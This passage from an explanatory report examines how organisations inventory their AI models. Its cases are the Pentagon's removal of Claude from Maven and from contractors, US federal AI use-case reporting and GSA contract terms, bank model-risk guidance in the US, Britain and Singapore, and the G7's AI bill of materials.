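Lawyers who advised contractors expected this. Franklin Turner of the law firm McCarter & English told Alper that it was "really hard for most vendors to certify" that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Turner gave the example of open-source code from Anthropic that a contractor may have copied into its software without noting the origin. Some readings of the order would cover such code, even though it may have nothing to do with a language model. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm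 Taft offered help to contractors that were "unsure whether Anthropic is embedded in vendors' products".

After Judge Lin's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the US government, made Anthropic's models available again on 3 April. A vendor could then sell a product with Claude to a civilian agency but had to keep Claude out of the version for the Pentagon. An inventory with a single entry for that product would be wrong for one of the two customers.

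### Taking Claude out of Maven

The best-documented removal took place in the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. The Pentagon knew that Claude was in the system, but finding everything that depended on it was difficult.

The military mainly used Claude to read large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, a person familiar with the work told CBS News. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, described it as sitting "on top" of existing software, in a few tightly controlled places. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on such a network takes minutes, but dealing with everything people have built around the model takes longer.

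Maven included prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code. A person familiar with the matter told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. An inventory entry with only a model name and a provider would not have listed any of those parts. Anyone planning the removal also needed to know which prompts were written for Claude, which workflows used its output and which staff relied on the results.

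The replacement then needed security approval. One contractor expected this recertification to take months. Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

Users had to adapt too. Scientific American pointed out that every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months had learned which answers to double-check. With a new model, they might look for Claude's errors and miss different ones. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to rely too much on machines, worried that this risk would be slightly higher in the early stages. An inventory should therefore record when a component's model changed, so that supervisors know when to check its output more closely.

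Public statements give only a rough timetable. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

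A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows, so a list of dependencies from March would have been incomplete by May. Another official said that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large sets of data, by hand in Excel. Such complaints also help to identify dependencies, because people who relied on a model without appearing on any list tend to make themselves known when someone switches it off. In a military system, though, that is a risky way to find them.

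### The evidence that Claude was gone

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move off Anthropic was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

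The timing is surprising given Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months, since Michael spoke only about six months after the designation. Both could be right, because Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, and replacing only the model inside an already approved system may need a much shorter review. Palantir may also have changed the model first and rebuilt the workflows later. It isn't clear from Michael's remarks which explanation is correct.

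The 90% figure for the military's classified systems is also hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether it was a share of systems, users, tasks or requests. If nine small systems had moved and one very large one had not, the Pentagon could truthfully report that 90% of systems had moved while most requests still went to Claude. Calculating a percentage also requires a total, so unless Michael was guessing, someone in the Pentagon must have had a list of the places where Claude ran on classified networks.

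Such a list is quite plausible. Claude was for a long time the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Palantir hosted it. Staff can open an account with an outside provider from an office computer, but not from a classified network. With so few ways to reach Claude, the operator of the hosting service could count requests to it and see when they stopped. Those counts would be much stronger evidence than a questionnaire because they come from running systems, but outsiders can't inspect the records because the networks are secret.

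The evidence about contractors was weaker, and the public knows even less about it. Contractors made their declarations by ticking a box on a form, which does not show whether they relied on a scan of their code, letters from suppliers or a short conversation with the head of IT. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but it does not help a company find a model that its supplier hasn't mentioned.

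The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many contractors replied, how many found Claude or what kinds of use they reported. Without those numbers, it is impossible to say what the search found or to estimate its recall. Officials could have had specialists check the code, network logs and supplier contracts of a few dozen companies that reported no use, but there is no public sign that anyone did this. If the specialists had found Claude at a fifth of those companies, the Pentagon would have had a rough estimate of how many of the other negative answers were wrong.

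Several kinds of use could have remained after a search that appeared successful. Officials and contractors told Air Force Times that they were considering whether to remove Anthropic's products in a way that would let them restore the products quickly if the Pentagon changed its mind. A contractor might do this by switching off the connection to Claude but leaving the code in place. A scan of the code would then still find Claude, while a network log would show no connection to it. The orders did not make clear which of these checks determined whether Claude had been removed.

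Exemptions and private use are also hard to see from outside. In April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's tools, according to *Compliance Implications of Anthropic’s Dispute with the Pentagon*, a blog post by Ethixbase360, which sells compliance services. The post does not establish whether the agency had an exemption. In September one US official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and finishing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official did not say whose work this was. If it was the government's, it was shadow AI on a private computer, which neither the Pentagon's search nor a contractor's form would reach.

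Contractors had to look only for Anthropic's products, so even a perfect search would show whether and where they used Claude, but not which models they used from OpenAI, Google or anyone else. Labrynth resolved its problem with the ban by moving its products from Claude to Gemini, but its software may contain as many model components as before. If the government designated another AI company next year, a contractor would have to search again unless it could check a list of every model it found during the first search.

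The courts may give contractors a different reason to have kept good records. In August, Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On 25 September, four days before the Pentagon's deadline, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quoted the majority as finding a security risk in the "continued integration of Claude" into military information systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor did the integrating. "Integration" clearly describes an embedded model, but much less clearly describes code that Claude wrote and that runs without Claude.

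After that ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Breaking Defense pointed out that if Anthropic eventually wins, a judge could require agencies and contractors to reverse much of the removal. To do that, they would need to know what they had removed and from where.

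## The US government's public list of AI uses

The Trump administration also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. To find it, these agencies could start from a public inventory of AI uses that most of the federal government must update every year. In the 2025 edition, 25 entries named Claude, most from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. An official who relied on those entries could have missed other uses of Claude, because the inventory counts purposes instead of models and agencies may report many everyday uses of AI in a few general lines.

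### Who reports and what they count

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress later required it by law in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every federal agency to report except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An agency that used no AI had to post a notice on its website.

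Agencies count AI by use case, which OMB defined as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The list includes uses that an agency is still developing or testing, and a discontinued use stays on it for one more year. Agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They should include anything else they are unsure about.

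Agencies had to send their 2025 lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post them on their websites by 28 January 2026. OMB then combined the lists into a single public file. It is unclear whether OMB has issued instructions for the 2026 edition, so the rules may differ.

The form has 23 general fields, such as the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor's name and whether the use involves personal data. Nine more fields apply to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The details agencies must state for these uses include whether they tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal against the outcome.

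The form has no field for a model's name or version. An agency can mention the model in a free-text answer, but if a vendor has built a product on Claude, the agency can complete the form correctly by naming only the vendor. The form also has no field for how the agency found the use or checked the entry, so a reader can't tell whether an entry came from a manager's memory or a technical search.

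### The 2025 totals

The combined inventory contains 3,611 individual use cases from 56 agencies. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those. A version of Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries.

These totals don't show how many AI systems are running. Most of the entries were still in development or on trial, and agencies had already retired about 9% of them, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

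Year-to-year growth is also hard to interpret. Government Executive compared the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and calculated a rise of 105%. FedScoop reported a rise of nearly 70%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. FedScoop most likely started from a later, longer version of the 2024 list. It also counted fewer agencies, roughly 40.

NASA accounts for about a quarter of the smaller increase. Its list grew from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used. NASA had begun to list research and development projects that it had previously left out.

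The 102 Copilot entries are an equally poor measure of how widely federal employees use Copilot. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A single entry can therefore cover thousands of people doing many different jobs. Some Copilot entries may also involve Claude, depending on which version the agency bought and how it set the product up, but the form has no questions about either.

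### AI in everyday products

The inventory covers models inside purchased software. OMB told agencies to report AI whether it stands alone or is embedded in another system, and whether the agency or someone else developed it. But OMB called it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products, so it listed 20 common uses that agencies could report collectively. An agency certifies on a form that it uses AI in one of these ways and publishes this once, however many offices are involved.

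Suppose a government agency ran the invented insurer's claims system. Four of its six model components do jobs that are on OMB's list.

| Component | Matching common use | Likely form of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Email classifier | Prioritising and categorising incoming email | Collective |
| Local search model | Searching agency information | Collective |
| Summariser | Summarising the key points of a lengthy report | Collective |
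| Letter drafting | Generating first drafts of documents | Collective |
| Document reader | None | Individual entry |
| Nightly script | None | Individual entry |

The agency's own developers built the email classifier and the search model, so a cautious official might list those two individually. OMB justified collective reporting by referring to commercial products, but the 20 descriptions cover only tasks, not who built the software.

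The agency is least likely to know about the two components that need individual entries. The document reader came through a supplier's supplier, and an analyst runs the nightly script without permission. If the agency relied on a staff questionnaire, it could therefore certify four common uses, submit no individual entries and believe it had reported everything. The public would learn that the agency uses AI to sort email and summarise reports, but not that it uses a model to read medical records or flag people for suspected fraud.

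Agencies must list any high-impact use individually, even if the task is on the list of common uses. Veterans Affairs did this with an entry called "Summarization of Clinical Data". Summarising a long report is normally harmless, but a summary that omits a patient's allergy can lead to the wrong treatment.

How well this exception works depends on what agencies accept as a "principal basis" for a decision. If an adjuster reads a model's summary and rejects a claim, the agency can argue that the adjuster's judgement was the principal basis. Most model components in office systems prepare material for a person in this way. Agencies presumed 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were high-impact but then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had cited the "principal basis" wording, and called that definition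 "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

That test would cover many more uses, including the summariser and perhaps the search model, since an adjuster may look at similar old cases before deciding. Agencies would then have to test and monitor a lot of low-risk software. Even so, it seems the better test for deciding which uses need an individual entry, because an entry takes much less work than a full set of safeguards.

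### A different rule for buying software

The government treats the same products differently when it buys them. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo known as M-25-22, sets rules for agencies' AI contracts. The rules do not apply to "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", an exemption that comes from the definition of an AI system in the Advancing American AI Act. For the inventory, OMB uses a definition of AI from a 2019 defence law.

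An agency decides whether a product is exempt from the AI purchasing rules by asking whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but it would probably be covered if the agency used it mainly for its AI functions. The inventory instructions list "Using AI-assisted tools in word processors" as one of 20 common uses, so agencies may have to report a tool that they bought without following the purchasing rules.

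The case-management suite would probably not be exempt, because its maker sells it to insurers, not the general public. But the agency may have signed the contract before the suite had a summariser. Vought told agencies only to consider, where relevant, requiring vendors to announce new AI features in advance. If the contract lacks this requirement, the agency may not learn of the summariser until an employee notices it.

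### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the early inventories for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It examined 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 reported a total of about 1,200 uses and three reported none. GAO compared the entries with the official requirements and interviewed officials. Five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that omitted whether a system was already in operation. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

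This method can reveal blank fields and some false positives. It is much less likely to reveal a use that an agency left out, because the auditors start from the agency's own list. The finding that five of 20 agencies were "comprehensive" therefore describes the entries they submitted and does not estimate the share of their AI uses that they listed.

An inventory can pass such a check and still contain little useful information, as the Department of Homeland Security's shows. GAO found gaps in the department's inventory in 2024, but in February 2026 it found that the latest one contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to check faces and fingerprints. According to the entry, the immigration agency does not own, train, test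 or evaluate the models, which belong to another part of the department. When asked about monitoring for harm, the agency said it had set up sufficient protocols but gave no results.

Another entry describes ELITE, a tool that resembles the insurer's document reader. It extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers check these leads before they act. The department first presumed that this was a high-impact use and then decided that it was not, so the safeguards required for high-impact uses did not apply. EconoTimes also cited an earlier audit in which the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found 66 uses that the department had recorded on an internal list but kept off the public one without formal justification.

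The Small Business Administration, which lends to small companies, published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. GAO auditors recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agency set up policies to make sure it reports every year.

In September the agency's inspector general found that the new list omitted a model the agency was testing to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general considered this use high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. If the seven listed uses are real and this was the only omission, the list had a recall of 88% (seven of eight uses). The true figure could be lower, since nobody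 appears to have searched the whole agency. The percentage also understates the importance of this omission, because an accusation of fraud can do serious harm.

Timing may partly explain the omission. The agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot in January 2026, after the deadline for reporting to OMB. But it published its inventory two months later, and OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists as their use of AI changes.

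The Defense Department is outside this system but has been working on its own inventory. GAO (2022) recommended that it draw up a high-level plan for the process, and the department agreed.

### Whether to group common uses

The main argument for collective reporting is that it saves work. Suppose an agency has 200 offices, and each uses the assistant in its word processor for five common tasks. Reporting each office's tasks separately would produce 1,000 nearly identical entries, equal to more than a quarter of the current federal inventory. Someone would have to write and update them, and anyone looking for a system that affects people's rights would have to search through them. GAO's 2023 audit strengthens this argument because it found that most agencies could not fill in every field correctly even when the whole inventory had only about 1,200 entries.

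Grouping also helps officials focus on the uses that can do the most harm. An official with one week for the inventory will probably do more good by checking how a fraud model was tested than by describing how each of 200 offices drafts memos.

Collective lines make it hard for an agency to find where it uses a particular model. If a provider discovers that one version of its model drops negative words such as "not" from summaries, an agency has to find every place where that version summarises text. A line stating that the agency summarises reports with AI does not identify the version. The order to stop using Anthropic's products raised the same difficulty, because a collective line need not name a company.

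Grouping by task also combines uses with very different risks. One office may use a summariser for newsletters and another for complaints about unsafe housing. The high-impact exception should separate them, but an agency can only apply it if somebody has looked at each use. If officials certify "summarising" for the whole agency without asking the individual offices, they may never learn that one of them is summarising housing complaints.

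A list of products would avoid much of this with little effort. The agency with 200 offices could publish one entry for its word processor, naming the vendor, the models the vendor discloses and the tasks for which employees use them. FedScoop reported that some agencies published separate lists of their commercial AI products for the first time in 2025. These included chatbots and the AI features in Adobe's programs and iPhones. Such a list would not show every job that a model does, but officials could use it to see which vendors to call.

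### What vendors must disclose

Agencies can name the models inside purchased products only if vendors tell them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have required contractors to disclose all AI systems used in performing a contract within 30 days of winning it. Contractors would also have had to give 30 days' notice before making important changes to those systems or adding another AI supplier. If a product switched between several models, the government would have been able to see which one it used and why.

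Under those terms, the vendor of the suite would have told the agency about the document reader. If the agency had bought its gateway under such a contract, the records of model choices would have shown which model wrote each letter. The terms would not have revealed the nightly script, because no vendor supplied it to the agency.

Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower draft in June. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products and those whose function was "incidental" to the purchase. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) pointed out that GSA did not define "incidental". Under the new draft, contractors did not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, and the terms applied only if a language model processed government data. CGP, an association of government contractors, objected in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions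 Comments* (2026) that even "processed by" was ambiguous.

GSA issued the final terms at the end of September, effective 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, they apply when a language model handles government data and is a material feature of what the government buys. They expressly include document and productivity tools with language models, so everyday office programs are no longer exempt merely because they are common products. They do not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems, or if the agency neither needs nor uses the product's language-model functions.

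It is unclear whether the duty to disclose every AI system survived. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described several duties in the final terms but did not mention a general duty to name models. Some of the remaining duties could still reveal indirect dependencies. The main contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors and pass the terms on to those that handle government data. The vendor of the suite would therefore have to ask the maker of the document reader about its language model, although the answer might stay in the vendor's files.

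Contractors must also report a significant change within seven days if it substantially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. Under that term alone, a vendor that replaced the summariser's model with one it considered equally good would not have to tell the agency. The agency's inventory could then list the old model until the contract ended.

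## Model inventories in banks

US banks were keeping lists of models for their supervisors long before federal agencies had to list their uses of AI. In April 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. In the guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, they asked each bank to keep one inventory of all its models, make people responsible for each model, and have it checked by others who had no stake in it.

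In the guidance, "models" meant calculations, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Whether a language model counted was debatable. In April 2026 the agencies replaced the guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, which produces text or images. A bank can now follow the guidance fully without listing any language model that writes summaries or letters.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

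A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes. The inventory described in a copy of that version, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), covers models in use, under development or recently retired. Each part of a bank may keep its own list, but one party has to maintain a list for the whole firm.

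An entry describes the model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. It also names the people responsible for developing and validating the model, and gives the dates of past and planned validations. Validation means checking that a model performs as intended. Each model has an owner, usually in the business unit that uses it, who is accountable for its use and has to report new or changed models promptly.

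A variation of a model that needs its own validation gets its own inventory entry, with a cross-reference to the others. Under that rule, a bank that used the same language model to sort complaints and to summarise loan files would have two entries, and could still see that a fault in the model might affect both uses.

The guidance extended these duties to models bought from vendors. Banks had to obtain test results, a statement of the model's limits and evidence of how it worked. They then had to validate their own use of the model. They also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

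### Whether a summary is a "quantitative estimate"

In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Suppose a small company applies for a loan, and a language model condenses its accounts, tax returns, property valuation and letters into one page for the loan officer.

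A language model's method fits the definition because it generates text by calculating probabilities for the next piece of text. Its input also fits, because the guidance accepted qualitative inputs, in the FDIC's words, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature".

A page of prose doesn't meet that condition on the most natural reading. A sentence saying that the company's sales are recovering is a description, even if it rests on numbers. The summariser does calculate probabilities, but they concern the next word, not the borrower. Someone could still argue that it counts as a model, because the guidance divided a model into a part that takes in data, a part that turns the data into estimates, and a part that translates the estimates into useful business information. The probabilities would be the estimates, and the summary would be the translation. But the same argument would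 make the predictive text on an employee's phone a bank model.

The component is harder to classify when its summary includes numbers. A language model that copies annual sales from the accounts has transcribed a figure, but one that decides which months are typical and reports their average has arguably made an estimate. The same component could therefore meet the definition for one loan file and not for the next. A developer could also change its status by adding one sentence to the prompt to request a risk rating from 1 to 5. The guidance expressly mentioned models that rank risks, so the component would then probably belong in the inventory, even with its supplier and code unchanged.

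A prose summary was probably not a model under the 2011 guidance. A footnote said that qualitative methods outside the definition should still be under "a rigorous control process", but did not say that banks should list them. This gap mattered because a bad summary can do the same damage as a bad calculation. If a summary leaves out an applicant's second mortgage, a loan officer may approve a loan that the bank would otherwise have refused.

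The summariser could still have appeared in the inventory as a source of another model's inputs. The FDIC's text called it useful to list the type and source of those inputs. If a credit-scoring formula used a sales figure from the summary, a careful owner would have recorded the summariser as the source.

### What applies in the United States now

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April, narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. It excluded simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models.

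| Program that processes the loan file | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex statistical formula that estimates the chance of default | A model | A model |
| Language model that writes a prose summary | Probably not a model | Out of scope |
| Language model that writes a risk rating from 1 to 5 | Probably a model | Out of scope |
| Spreadsheet that divides debt by income | Arguable | Excluded as simple arithmetic |

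The new rule settles the argument about summaries. But if a bank replaces the statistical formula it uses for ratings with a language model, the guidance no longer covers those ratings, even though the language model may be harder to check.

The agencies also weakened what they say about inventories. In 2011 they wrote that banks "should maintain" one. In 2026 they called it "common industry practice" and no longer mentioned recently retired models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's earlier threshold was $1 billion and, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the other two agencies had none. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

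Banks still have to control generative AI, but the footnote leaves them to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell stressed that the exclusion does not exempt these tools from the general expectations for banks. American Banker published a complaint that the approach leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026), the consulting firm CRA still described that request as planned.

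Bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

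The OCC followed on 4 November by announcing a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a "complete inventory" among the things that may support good governance. Before deploying a system, a bank may also document the system's purpose, the data it can reach and the actions it can take, and link this information to the system's owner in the inventory.

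The framework sets no requirements for banks, but a bank that expects an examiner to ask what AI it uses has a good reason to prepare a list.

The framework also suggests that banks would do better to sort inventory entries by risk. The OCC (2026) advised examiners that risk may depend more on the consequences of failure, the system's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. It added that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the loan summariser deserves attention because it influences decisions, whether or not its output contains a number.

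### Wider definitions in Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In it, the Bank of England asks them to identify their models and keep an inventory. The definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a loan summary could qualify as an output whether or not prose counts as an estimate. A bank would still have to decide whether a language model is a "quantitative method", but that question is much easier to answer.

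Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), drafted guidelines for AI instead of models. It published the draft on 13 November 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft asked financial institutions to identify AI use across the organisation, keep accurate AI inventories and assess each use by its impact, complexity and how far the institution relies on it.

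MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later, and institutions may phase them in. Xinhua's summary does not mention the inventory, but the guidelines expect institutions to identify and manage AI risks throughout a system's life, which they could hardly do without some record of their systems.

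The final guidelines also hold institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). If the invented insurer were in Singapore, it could not excuse an error in a medical claim by saying that its vendor's supplier owned the document reader. This accountability gives the insurer a reason to ask about such models, but doesn't oblige a foreign supplier to answer. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance (Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

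### How a bank keeps its list accurate

A bank can first record a model at **intake**, before anyone uses it. The developer or buyer fills in a form, and a central team decides whether the system is a model and how much testing it needs. The 2011 guidance allowed banks to use a model with serious faults only under very tight constraints. Intake works well for software that a bank builds or buys, but it can miss a summariser that a vendor adds to a product the bank already has, because nobody at the bank buys anything or starts a project.

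Many banks therefore add periodic **attestation**, which the 2011 guidance did not mention. Once or twice a year, the head of each business unit receives the unit's entries and signs a statement that they are correct and complete. The entries are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to confirm that nothing is missing, as the Pentagon's contractors found when they had to certify that they used no Anthropic products.

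The wording of the question also affects the answer. A head of lending who thinks of the summariser as a feature of the loan software will honestly say no when asked whether the unit has unlisted "models". A bank would probably learn more by sending the unit a list of its software and asking which programs write, sort or summarise text.

**Independent validators**, who should have no stake in the result, mainly test models that the bank has already listed. For a default formula, they can compare its forecasts with the borrowers who later defaulted. A language model's summary of a loan file predicts no outcome they can check, so they might take 200 files, mark the facts that matter to a lending decision and count how many the summaries omit. If a vendor keeps its code secret, they can still change one fact in a file, such as the size of a debt, and check whether the summary changes with it.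 Validators can also discover unlisted components by tracing where a model's inputs come from.

Validation results go out of date. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and for new validation after material changes. A provider can change what it serves under a fixed name, as the tests of model names showed, so a bank may not know that a material change has happened.

Internal audit is the check best suited to finding what is missing from the inventory. The FDIC's text said auditors should assess the inventory's "accuracy and completeness". They could do this by choosing some decisions, such as loan approvals, and tracing every document and figure behind them to its source. If they found 40 components in ten processes and the inventory contained 30 of them, the inventory's recall for those processes would be 75%. The 2026 guidance still calls for auditors to evaluate how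 a bank manages its models, but it no longer specifically mentions checking whether the inventory is complete.

Examiners come from outside the bank and have the legal power to ask for its records. They also visit many banks, so an examiner who has seen a summariser in one bank's loan software can ask why another bank with the same software hasn't listed it.

No supervisor appears to have published a figure for how complete banks' AI inventories are. MAS drew on a review of AI use at major banks when it drafted its guidelines, according to Fintech News Singapore, but that review may not have measured what the banks' inventories omit. Some banks may know how complete their inventories are from their own audits, but outsiders would not normally see those findings because, under the 2011 guidance, auditors reported them to the bank's board.

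### The cost of listing small components

The bank system improves on a questionnaire or the federal list by making a named person answerable for each model and having someone else check that person's work. But this depends on somebody first recognising the component as a model. An owner can't report a summariser that looks like an ordinary button in the loan software, and a validator normally tests only what an owner has reported.

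If every entry in a bank's model inventory leads to a full validation, a manager who wants to use a new tool soon will be tempted to argue that it isn't a model. Suppose a bank has 300 small language-model components and each validation takes one specialist three weeks. Validating them all would take 900 weeks, or about 20 years for one person.

Banks could reduce this temptation by deciding separately whether to list a component and whether to validate it. The 2026 guidance already allows a similar approach for the models it covers, letting a bank simply identify an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. For language models, a bank would write a short entry for every known component and fully validate only those whose errors could do serious harm. It would fully validate the loan summariser but not a tool that drafts meeting invitations, and it could still find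 both if their provider reported a fault.

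## The G7's bill of materials for AI systems

A bank can look up a faulty model in its inventory only if it knows which models are in the software it buys. For ordinary code, software makers can list the components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable parts list that many companies already collect. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies working with the European Commission, published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. It is a voluntary guide to what an SBOM should contain when a product uses AI. Many people call this kind of SBOM an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

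### Log4j and the purpose of an SBOM

An SBOM is like the list of ingredients on a packet of food, except that many of the ingredients have ingredients of their own. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) printed part of one for deepface, a program that analyses faces. One entry gives the name "facenet-pytorch", version 2.5.3, the author, the licence and an identifier that other programs can look up. Facenet-pytorch is a code library that comes with pre-trained models for finding and recognising faces, but the entry doesn't mention those models.

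The usual argument for SBOMs is Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to keep a log of events. On 10 December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a computer by getting a program to log specially written text. Owners could install a corrected version, but first they had to find out which of their products contained the library. Most had never chosen it, because it had come inside other products, sometimes several layers down. Zhang and colleagues estimated that it was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Officials estimated that the flaw left hundreds of millions of devices exposed, according to CBS News.

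An owner with a complete SBOM for every product could have searched the files for "log4j" and had a list of affected products the same day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one US federal department instead spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw. That is about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

None of the nearly 80 organisations consulted for the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) had used a software inventory to find Log4j, according to FedScoop. Some had no SBOMs, which the board attributed to a lack of standard data formats. The incident is therefore good evidence that owners need such lists, but not that the lists work in an emergency.

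### Different generators, different lists

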